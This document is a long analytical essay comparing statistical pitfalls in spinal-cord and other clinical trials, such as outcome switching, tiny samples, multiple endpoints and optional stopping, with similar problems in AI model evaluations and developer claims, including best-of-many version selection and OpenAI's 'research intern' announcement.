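Japan's conditional approvals give a slightly better idea of how often treatments that look promising early on later fail. Every product approved this way must be shown to work by a deadline, so the set of cases does not depend on which failures people remember. But only two products had reached the end of the process before Stemirac, and 春夏冬 describes what happened to them.

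Terumo's HeartSheet is a sheet of cells grown from the patient's own skeletal muscle. The company applied for full approval in September 2023, and the health ministry's advisory council rejected the application in July 2024 because the follow-up data did not show efficacy. AnGes's Collategene is a gene therapy for ulcers caused by blocked arteries. It received a five-year conditional approval in March 2019, but the post-marketing survey did not reproduce the results of the trials behind that approval. AnGes withdrew its application for full approval, and the conditional approval lapsed in June 2024.

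Three products, one of which succeeded, are too few to estimate a failure rate. Five more were still collecting data in March 2026, with deadlines from 2028 to 2032, so the record will become more informative.

When the council rejected HeartSheet, it added that this did not invalidate the original conditional approval. That fits the lower legal standard for conditional approval, but it also means patients may spend years receiving a product based on a presumption that turns out to be wrong. The deadline limits how long this can last. Without it, the early results would have remained the main evidence for both products.

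### Two small studies that claim less

A team with very few patients can still describe its results accurately. A team at Keio University in Tokyo treated four people with grade A injuries, two to four weeks after injury, using neural cells grown from iPS cells (adult cells returned to an embryo-like state). Safety was the primary objective and efficacy the secondary one. The team had planned to treat four patients and included all four in the analysis.

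Keio University reported in *Completion of Follow-Up Observations in Clinical Study on Regenerative Medicine* (2025) that one patient improved to grade C and another to grade D. In a Japanese database of patients with injuries of similar severity, only 10–12% reached grade C or better. The trial patients' median gain in motor score was 13 points, compared with about 4 to 7 in the database. The university concluded that the treatment "may have potential efficacy".

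That wording fits the evidence. If each patient had a 10–12% chance of reaching grade C without the cells, at least two out of four would do so about 5–7% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely but plausible explanation. The calculation also assumes that the four patients had the same prospects as those in the database, and the ProCord trial shows that this assumption can be unsafe. Keio University still plans to work towards practical use of the treatment, so it matters whether the next study has controls.

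The second example is a trial of NSI-566, a line of neural stem cells that surgeons inject into the spinal cord. Abraham, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term safety and clinical outcomes from a single-site phase 1 study*, followed three patients with old, complete spinal cord injuries in the neck for up to five years. The primary endpoint was safety in the first six months, and none of the three had complications in that period. One patient died of a cardiac arrest after more than four years, and an independent medical review found no evidence linking the death to the treatment.

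The secondary results were mixed. One patient gained a level of motor function but lost a level of sensation. Another lost a level of motor function on both sides, and the third had no motor change. Electrical recordings of muscle activity improved in all three, and a team looking for a success could have led with that result. Abraham and colleagues instead called the changes "exploratory and not indicative of efficacy", and noted that all three patients had received weeks of physical therapy after surgery.

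They also state that they defined every primary and secondary endpoint in the original protocol. Platt and colleagues provide some outside support for this, since they listed the same primary endpoint in 2020, while the patients were still in follow-up. Their description also shows that the trial fell short of its plan to treat four patients with neck injuries.

Much the same team had described an earlier group more favourably. In *Long-term clinical and safety outcomes from a single-site phase 1 study*, Martin, Cleary and colleagues (2024) gave NSI-566 to four patients with chest-level injuries. The abstract reports that two had lasting electrical evidence of improvement, along with better motor and sensory scores, "at five years post-transplantation". The body of the paper says that all the patients still had grade A injuries and that none of the changes improved their function. Its table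 of examinations shows that one of the two improved patients last attended at 42 months and could not travel after that. Martin and colleagues were open about the lack of controls and statistical power, but the abstract alone gives a much stronger impression of the treatment.

### How often teams switch endpoints

To detect a switched endpoint, an auditor needs the published report and a plan written before the results were known. In the 1990s that plan was usually a confidential protocol. For *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues got access to the protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and compared them with the published articles.

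Chan and colleagues' audit covered 102 trials. In 62% of them, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary endpoint by the time they published. The odds of being reported in full were more than twice as high for statistically significant efficacy results as for non-significant ones. When asked whether they had left out any endpoints, 42 of the 49 trial teams that answered said no, despite clear evidence that they had.

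High-quality trials with government funding did better, but 40% of them still had a different primary endpoint in the publication. In the typical trial, the team incompletely reported 31% of the efficacy endpoints and 59% of the harm endpoints. Incomplete reporting of harms can mislead readers just as badly as the exaggerated benefits that people usually worry about with outcome switching.

Registration made audits much easier. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require teams to register their trials before enrolling patients. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) checked 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in 2008.

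Fewer than half of the trials, 147, were adequately registered, meaning that the team had recorded a clear primary endpoint before the trial ended. The rest had no registration, a late one or a vague one. Among the 147, the published primary endpoint differed from the registered one in 46 (31%). Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result. If the changes had been innocent corrections, they should have made the results look worse about as often as better.

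The 31% is about half the figure from the Danish protocols, but the comparison doesn't show that registration halved switching. The two audits covered different fields and decades. Mathieu and colleagues also measured discrepancies only in properly registered trials, whose teams may have been more careful than most. Registry entries are also shorter than protocols, so auditors have less to compare.

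For six weeks in late 2015, the COMPare team at the University of Oxford checked every new trial in five leading medical journals and wrote to the journal to correct any undeclared discrepancy it found. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter. On average, the trial teams had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary endpoints and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added about five new endpoints per trial without declaring them as new.

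The figure of 58 trials, or 87%, covers more than outcome switching in the strict sense, because COMPare counted omissions and additions of both primary and secondary endpoints. A paper that reported its primary endpoint perfectly could still prompt a letter by omitting one secondary measurement.

The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* printed letters but also published a detailed objection to the project's method. COMPare judged trial reports against a protocol published before the trial began or, if there was none, the first registry entry. The editors argued that this ignored later amendments and unpublished protocols, and that first registry entries are often vague or out of date. They warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate picture of the quality of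 trial reporting.

COMPare answered that trial teams may change their endpoints, but that CONSORT, the reporting standard all five journals had endorsed, requires them to declare and explain the change in the article. This seems the stronger position on what an article should contain, because someone reading only the article cannot distinguish an approved amendment from a switch made after the results were known. The editors' objection matters more for estimates of bias, since some of the undeclared changes COMPare counted were probably harmless.

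An outsider could audit an AI evaluation report in the same way only if the developer had left a dated plan to compare it with. The dispute over COMPare suggests that the plan would also need to record later amendments, or the developer and the auditor will argue about which version counts.

### Changed endpoints in spinal cord trials

The primary endpoint changed in ProCord, a spinal cord cell trial. Its published design set the assessment at 12 months after treatment, but the abstract of the results gives it as six months or more and does not mention the earlier plan. Judging by these two documents, this looks like the kind of discrepancy that COMPare wrote letters about.

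The circumstances suggest an ordinary reason for the change. A backer withdrew its money for reasons unrelated to the results, so the developer stopped recruiting in March 2006 and cancelled the remaining follow-up visits that November. By then 33 patients had completed 12 months, one nine months and eight six months. The shorter period let the team include the nine patients who had not reached 12 months. Even with the change, the result favoured the controls. The case shows why Prieto and colleagues want auditors to consider the timing, reason and effect of a mismatch before they call it bias.

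A registration may also be too vague for anyone to tell whether the team kept to it. *Stem Cells in Spinal Cord Injury (SCI2)* (2019) is the ClinicalTrials.gov entry for a randomised trial of Neuro-Cells, a treatment made from the patient's own bone marrow. Its September 2023 version lists four primary endpoints. The first is "physical changes" on an examination checklist, with no indication of which changes would count. The second is clearly defined as 5 additional points in motor score after six months.

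The third endpoint compares patients who received the cells late with "placebo treated patients" at month 12, but the design gives the placebo group the cells after six months, so no untreated patients remain by then. The fourth covers changes in sensation and in automatic functions of the body, again without a threshold. The entry does not specify whether the treatment must succeed on all four endpoints or only one. The team could report any of them as a primary endpoint without switching endpoints. The trial may still be a good one, as it has a placebo group and blinded examiners, and a fuller protocol may settle these questions. But a reader could not tell from the public entry alone whether the trial had succeeded.

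NervGen set a better example when it chose a new endpoint. The company is developing NVG-291, a drug intended to help the nervous system repair itself. Its earlier trial had two primary endpoints, which measured electrical signals from the brain to a hand muscle and to a leg muscle. Only the hand signal improved significantly. For its next trial, a phase 3 study called RESTORE, the company has chosen a test of hand function as the primary endpoint, in which patients turn a key in a lock, screw a nut onto a bolt, pour water from a bottle into a glass and put pegs into holes.

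In *New Primary Endpoint For Tetraplegia Drug Gets Support From Patients*, a June 2026 interview in Clinical Leader, NervGen's chief executive, Adam Rogers, said the company had discussed this endpoint with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the trial began. Both considered it the most sensitive test of whether the drug improves function. The trial will enrol people with partial neck injuries, all of whom have some difficulty using their hands. They will join at least a year after injury, when little natural recovery remains.

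NervGen may well have chosen to measure the hand because the results of its first trial looked better there than in the leg. That is a legitimate use of exploratory results, as long as the company tests the new endpoint on new patients. The account of the FDA's view comes from NervGen's chief executive, so the registered protocol will be better evidence of what the company and the agency agreed.

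### Whether registration changed the results

Registration clearly helps auditors find switched endpoints, and it may also make published results more accurate. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

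The difference is far too large to attribute to chance. But all of the later trials were on a public registry and none of the earlier ones were, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effect of anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved a great deal, so a new drug that would once have shown a clear benefit over very little treatment now had to add to the benefits of statins and good blood pressure control. Researchers may also have found the most effective drugs first and had weaker candidates left to test. Either change would have lowered the success rate even if nobody had switched an endpoint.

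Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternative explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo instead of an active comparison treatment had not changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to succeed than the rest. These checks help, but they cover only explanations the researchers thought of and could measure.

The most persuasive evidence comes from the 25 later trials, 12 of which found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measurement other than the primary endpoint. If those teams had been free to choose their primary endpoint after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have looked successful, which is close to the rate before 2000. Changes in medicine over time do not affect this comparison, because it uses the same trials and patients. It shows that choosing endpoints afterwards could have produced much of the difference between the earlier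 and later trials, but not that the earlier teams did so.

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the research plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers have collected the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers from roughly the same period. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

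This comparison avoids the problem of comparing different decades, but researchers choose which format to use. They may prefer a Registered Report when they doubt the hypothesis, because the journal will publish the paper whatever the result. Many of the Registered Reports were also replications, often of findings that there was already reason to question. Replications cannot explain the whole gap, because only about half of the results were positive even among the Registered Reports that tested a new hypothesis.

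The format also affects more than the choice of endpoint. Researchers have to commit to an analysis, reviewers can correct a weak design before the study starts, and the journal publishes the result even if it is negative. In ordinary psychology, a missing negative study distorts the record as much as a switched endpoint does. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens therefore provide better evidence for the combination of early review, a fixed plan and guaranteed publication than for registration alone, since a team that registers its plan can still decide not to publish.

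## Why small samples and flexible endpoints produce false success

An ineffective treatment will sometimes look effective by luck. Luck affects a small trial more than a large one, and a team that can choose among several endpoints, analyses or stopping points has more chances of getting a lucky result. Teams can make these choices without meaning to mislead anyone. Most of the arithmetic also applies to runs of an AI model, though repeated runs need extra care.

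### What four patients can show

If two of four patients recover, the observed rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. The lower limit is the true rate at which two or more of four patients would recover only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the true rate at which two or fewer would recover only 2.5% of the time. With 20 recoveries in 40 patients, the same method gives an interval of 34% to 66%.

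The result also has to be compared with what would happen without treatment. Keio University reported that two of four patients improved, against a background rate of 10–12%. If 11% of patients improve without treatment, the chance that none of four improves is 0.89⁴, or 63%, and the chance that exactly one improves is 31%. That leaves a 6% chance that two or more improve.

That 6% applies to a single trial chosen in advance. If 11 teams each gave an ineffective treatment to four such patients, there would be about an even chance that at least one team saw two or more recoveries. Readers would probably hear about that team and not the other ten. The 6% also depends on the background recovery rate. If each patient's real chance of recovery was 20%, two or more of the four would recover 18% of the time.

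### Why significant results exaggerate

A small trial that finds a real effect will usually overstate it. Suppose a drug truly adds 2 points of arm strength, and a trial measures this with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 4 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a result must be at least about twice the standard error from zero, or 7.8 points here. Any significant benefit the trial finds will therefore be at least 3.9 times the true benefit.

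If researchers published every such trial, the results would average the correct 2 points. But only about 8% of the trials would reach significance, and those would show an average effect of 9.6 points, nearly five times the true effect. Of these significant results, about one in 11 would be in the wrong direction, and only about 60% would have a 95% confidence interval that contained the true value.

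A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, which is 8% in this example. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin with even lower power, 6%, in which significant results were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign. These are extreme cases, but low power is common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the power of the median trial at 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

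The exaggerated effect can then make the next trial too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* gives an example in which a small study suggests that a drug lowers the rate of a bad event by 35%, so the team calculates that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The true reduction is 8%, and 500 patients are far too few to detect it. The second trial fails, and people conclude that the first result did not replicate, even though the drug has a small effect.

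A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the results that pass it still tend to exaggerate the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers uplift studies, sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05. At that threshold, a result in the arm-strength example would have to reach 11.2 points to count. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) makes the same objection to lower thresholds in general. Uplift studies need enough participants as well as a strict threshold, and readers need to see the results that missed it.

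### Several endpoints in one trial

At the 5% level, a test of an ineffective treatment gives a significant result one time in 20. With *k* independent endpoints, the chance that none is significant is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 23% for five endpoints and 40% for ten.

These figures include errors in both directions, so they also count cases where a harmless drug seems to do harm. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only false benefits. Each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of showing one, and the guidance puts the chance of at least one among ten endpoints at about 22%.

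Recruiting more patients does not solve the problem of flexible endpoints. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated studies of an ineffective treatment in which the researcher could report any significant endpoint out of ten. When the endpoints were uncorrelated, the false-positive rate was roughly 40%, and it appeared no lower with groups of 300 people than with groups of 30.

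Endpoints within a trial usually overlap, because a patient who gains strength will often gain independence too. Overlapping endpoints tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the risk of a false success. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, Lakens and Sainani, 2023) converts the overlap into an effective number of independent tests. The table gives the paper's figures for six endpoints. The values in the third column are approximate because they come from putting the effective number into the formula above.

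| Correlation between endpoints | Effective number of tests | Chance of at least one false success | Threshold that keeps the chance near 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 26% | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 23% | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 19% | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 13% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.050 |

Even a correlation of 0.6 leaves the risk at nearly four times its intended level. The threshold in the first row comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of endpoints. It is stricter than necessary when endpoints are correlated, but many teams make no correction. Bishop and colleagues cite a review of 209 neurology and psychiatry trials. Sixty of the trials had several primary endpoints, and 45 of those did not adjust for them.

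The chance of a false success also depends on how many endpoints must succeed. The registry entry for the Neuro-Cells trial lists four primary endpoints but no rule for how many must succeed. The chance could be as high as 19% if one is enough, but it is at most 5% if all four are required.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

A team can have the same problem after running only one test. Suppose a trial of an ineffective drug has equal numbers of patients with neck and chest injuries. The team sees in the data a larger difference among patients with neck injuries, thinks of a good anatomical reason for it, and tests only those patients. If the difference had been larger among patients with chest injuries, the team would have tested them instead and found a reason for that too.

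The team ran only one test, but it chose to test the larger of two chance differences. Its risk of a false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, the same as if it had run both tests and reported the better one. Vaccaro uses Gelman and Loken's term for this, the "garden of forking paths," in which the analyst runs one analysis but chooses it partly based on the data.

Such choices are often defensible on their own. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a researcher who tries up to 12 methods for identifying outliers, the extreme values that analysts sometimes remove, until one gives a significant result. The false-positive rate rose to almost 30%. They point out that people can find reasons they consider convincing for such choices afterwards, so the practice is not always deliberate cheating. In a survey they cite, more than 60% of researchers admitted to selectively reporting endpoints,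 and respondents rated this the most defensible of the questionable practices.

### Stopping when the results look good

Every look at the accumulating data gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how the risk grows when a team tests at evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference:

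| Number of looks | Chance of a false success at 0.05 per look | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The second look adds three percentage points to the risk of a false positive, instead of five, because it includes the patients from the first. But the risk grows with each look, and a team that could keep adding patients and testing indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference between two identical treatments.

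Pocock illustrated the correction with data from a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. He supposed that the team had planned five looks at the data. At the first look, with 25 patients, the tumours had shrunk in 45% of one group and 21% of the other. By the third look, with 76 patients, the difference had almost vanished (47% and 45%). At the last look, with 126 patients, the rates were 53% and 34%, with a p-value of about 0.04. A team that ignored its earlier looks would have called this a success. The corrected threshold for five looks is 0.0158, so Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

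O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, another correction, set a very strict threshold at the early looks and one close to the ordinary 5% at the last. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, repeated looks without correction raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and to about 11% with four, while O'Brien–Fleming boundaries kept it near 5%. The correction required only a slightly larger maximum sample, which grew from 500 to at most 519 with one interim look.

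Stopping a trial because the results look bad lowers the risk of a false success, since it only removes chances to succeed. The VX-210 trial stopped for that reason, but Nipro gave good results as one reason for ending the Stemirac trial. Nobody can calculate how much this raised the risk of a false success, because the team had set no success criterion and PMDA mentions no stopping rule. Running a trial without a stopping rule was once common. When Pocock surveyed cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of 40 teams had analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 that said whether they had a stopping rule had none.

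### The best of ten model versions

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. If the chance errors are independent and normally distributed, the published score will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average. With two versions the average excess is 0.56 standard errors, and with 50 it is 2.25.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives a real example of this noise. The study tested AI agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools, on 500 programming tasks. One agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times with identical settings. Its average score was 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, and its best was 26.4%. Publishing only the best run would have raised the reported score 2.5 points above the average without any change to the agent.

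The right standard error for this calculation depends on whether all ten versions attempt the same tasks. If they do, an unusually easy set raises every score equally and does not affect which one scores highest. Only the variation between runs then matters, which is 1.4 points here and gives an expected excess of about 2.2 points. If each version got a fresh random set of 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.9 points and the expected excess about 2.9.

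Human voting is also noisy. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

When the versions do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. According to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the expected overstatement is the winner's expected lead multiplied by the share of score variation due to noise. If noise accounts for half the variation, half the expected lead is real.

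Selection can also make a harmful change look useful. In another calculation from the same paper, a change makes a model worse by one point, and the test has a standard error of one point. A developer that keeps only changes with a measured gain will usually reject this one. When the developer accepts it, the measurement is 1.53 points too high on average, so the one-point loss looks like a gain of about half a point.

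The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on new tasks, because its earlier luck will not carry over. Developers can also correct the original score statistically. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that such a correction reduces the inflation, although models with nearly equal scores remain hard to rank.

### Flexible analysis and stopping in AI tests

Testers can also choose among prompts, scoring rules and models. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher reports the same human-like bias in three models from different families. Those results may be selected from a much larger search, which would make the check less demanding than it sounds. Suppose an arbitrary choice of prompt gives each model an even chance of showing the bias. Three models named in advance would all show it 12.5% of the time. If the researcher tests six and reports any three that show it, the chance of finding three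 rises to 66%.

Optional stopping is also common in AI testing. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a method for testing whether models understand trading charts, notes that testers routinely stop early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model or the results look clear. It proposes a test that remains valid whenever the tester stops. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model has no skill. If the hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 counts as significant at the 5% level no matter how often the tester checks.

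Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities may be tempted to stop improving their prompts while the score is still low. A significance test cannot correct for this, because it covers only the prompts they tried.

### A thousand runs of twenty tasks

Running each of 20 tasks 50 times gives 1,000 results, but they are not independent, because the model will pass an easy task nearly every time. Similarly, examining four patients 50 times each measures those four more precisely, but the sample is still four patients.

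The usual adjustment divides the total number of runs by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar a task's runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this formula and "pseudoreplication", the biologists' term for skipping the adjustment.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where the model's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes ρ one-third. With 50 runs per task, the design effect is 17.3, so the 1,000 runs give as much information as about 58 independent ones. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is roughly 13 points instead of 3.

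Running each task more times helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, a second run of each task cuts the variance of the score by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. A score from 20 tasks can therefore never be more precise than a score from 60 tasks run once. To learn how the model does on other tasks, the tester has to write more tasks.

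Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error of one model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Treating repeated answers as independent can distort results far more. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in trained models, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

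*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one agent configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks. Its 0.300 lead on a single task was enough to account for the whole difference. The author ran every task three times, averaged the repeats, and analysed five paired observations rather than 15.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent a model is. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. A single run of each task would have mixed this noise with any real difference between configurations.

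### Zero failures and perfect scores

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, and it also applies to patients. Nipro found no serious adverse events linked to Stemirac among 198 patients, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The approximation is too loose for very small groups, but solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives a limit of 53% for four patients.

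For models, *n* has to be the number of independent runs. Suppose a tester gives a model ten prompts 30 times each and sees no failures. If the 300 runs were independent, the limit would be about 1%. But if the model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way, the test is closer to ten runs, for which the limit is 26%.

The standard formula for error bars hides this uncertainty when the score is 0% or 100%. It multiplies the observed success rate by the failure rate, divides by the number of questions and takes the square root, so the result is zero when either rate is zero. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly therefore gets a score of 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which does not have this flaw, gives 84% to 100%.

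Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), also does poorly away from the extremes. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because many of the harder tests are small. Their examples include one with 15 competition mathematics problems and one with 75 data-science competitions.

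This limits Miller's correction too, because it relies on the same theorem. Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave unreliable intervals on small tests, and *GYROval* cites about 50 separate groups of questions as a usual minimum. For a large test like DROP, the correction is sound and makes a large difference.

### When a few cases are enough

Small samples can be convincing when the effect is large and the background rate is close to zero. If only 1% of patients recover without treatment, two or more recoveries among four patients would happen by chance in about one in 1,700 trials, compared with one in 16 when the background rate is 11%.

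The small sample weakens some of the Stemirac trial's results more than others. Five of its six grade A patients improved by at least one grade. With a background improvement rate of 30%, that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the small number of patients was not the main weakness of that result. All five grade C patients also improved, but at the usual rates of 65–75%, that would happen by chance 12–24% of the time.

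The two grade A patients who gained two grades are harder to judge. If the background rate is 3%, as in the databases that ProCord's developer consulted, at least two of six patients would gain two grades about 1% of the time. If it is 12%, as in ProCord's own control group, this would happen 16% of the time. The higher rate is probably too high for Stemirac's patients, since they began treatment later, but the probability depends heavily on which comparison is used. A large effect in a few patients also does not rule out observer bias, which these calculations do not account for.

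For AI models, the background rate can be practically zero, and when it is, one sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. A model will not write a correct proof of a hard theorem by guessing, however many versions or attempts the developer tries. Trying many versions or attempts becomes a problem only when a model can pass the test by luck. If a guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, 1,000 guesses will produce at least one success 63% of the time.

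Large differences between models also take few runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs per agent would detect an improvement 80% of the time, given the median noise in their experiments. An improvement of ten percentage points takes one run, two points take nine, and one point takes 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks, so the gap may differ on other work.

The argument therefore rescues some claims and not others:

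| Claim | Can a few cases be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works in a condition from which almost nobody recovers | Yes | Luck is a poor explanation, though bias remains possible |
| The treatment works in a condition from which many people recover | No | Natural recovery can produce the same result |
| The model can do this task | Yes | One verified success is enough if guessing cannot pass the test |
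| The model does this task reliably | No | The claim depends on the success rate |
| Model A is slightly better than model B | No | Noise between runs may be larger than the gap |
| The model rarely causes this harm | No | A few clean runs are compatible with a high rate |

An agent may be able to solve many more tasks than it can solve reliably. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times.

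## What AI developers' evaluation reports show

If the practices that make treatments look better than they are do the same for AI models, developers' reports can be expected to contain loose success criteria, convenient changes of measure and conclusions from small samples, and these should tend to help the developer. Readers can check for these features by asking what the developer fixed beforehand, what changed and when, how many tasks or people the result rests on, and what the developer concluded. It is harder to establish whether the features favour the developer. Mathieu and colleagues could tell which results switched endpoints favoured in clinical trials only because a registry held the original plans.

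### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal from the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), cites OpenAI's own measurements of how its researchers use coding agents. Whether OpenAI had a success criterion beforehand depends on two earlier descriptions by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Information reported the first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes the second from an interview with MIT Technology Review.

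| When | What OpenAI described |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | AI that can do research at the level of an intern, by September 2026 |
| March 2026 | A system that can take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days |
| September 2026 | A system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

OpenAI fixed the deadline in advance, and by March it had also settled on a rough idea of the tasks. But none of the three versions specifies which tasks count, how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI had a rough endpoint and no success criterion, much like the Sapporo team in the Stemirac trial.

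The September version adds that the tasks are "well-defined" and that a human directs the work, both of which make the goal easier to reach. It also replaces "a person" with "a skilled researcher", which makes the goal slightly harder. An intern normally works under direction on tasks defined by someone else, so the additions may only state what OpenAI already meant. This is not outcome switching, because the original goal was too vague to tell whether OpenAI had departed from it.

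The evidence for the claim is mixed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer. The analysis also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rates if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

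Much of the post measures activity instead of results. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents put in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. The equivalent in the knee trial would be counting the tablets patients swallowed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its indicators, such as the amount of code, are easy to gather but hard to interpret. It also notes that its researchers ran more experiments when they had more computing power.

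OpenAI published further figures in November, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are consistent with the September announcement, since an intern is allowed to have help. But the goal's weakness is that it has no threshold, so a rate of 15% or 60% would have been equally consistent with the announcement.

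The company used a new method for the November comparison and disclosed the change. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due to better models alone. A trial would have the same problem if it enrolled healthier patients each month.

In a staff survey also included in the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the coding agents. This suggests people who use the agents value them highly. But the question was hypothetical, the respondents work for the company that makes the agents, and no particular answer would have counted against the claim that the agents speed up research.

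OpenAI has a very large number of tasks to analyse, so sample size is not the problem here. More data would make the estimated success rate more precise, but it would not settle whether the rate is high enough to justify the word "intern".

### Twenty-seven private versions on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model under anonymous names without having to publish all the scores. Before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, plus another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain companies knew about the option.

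This is more like running 27 trials and publishing one than like outcome switching. The number of versions and the freedom to withhold scores are documented, but the scores of Meta's private versions are not, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose its public entry for its Arena score, or how much it gained if it did. As with the rumoured endpoint change in the Stemirac trial, there is evidence that it could have happened but not that it did.

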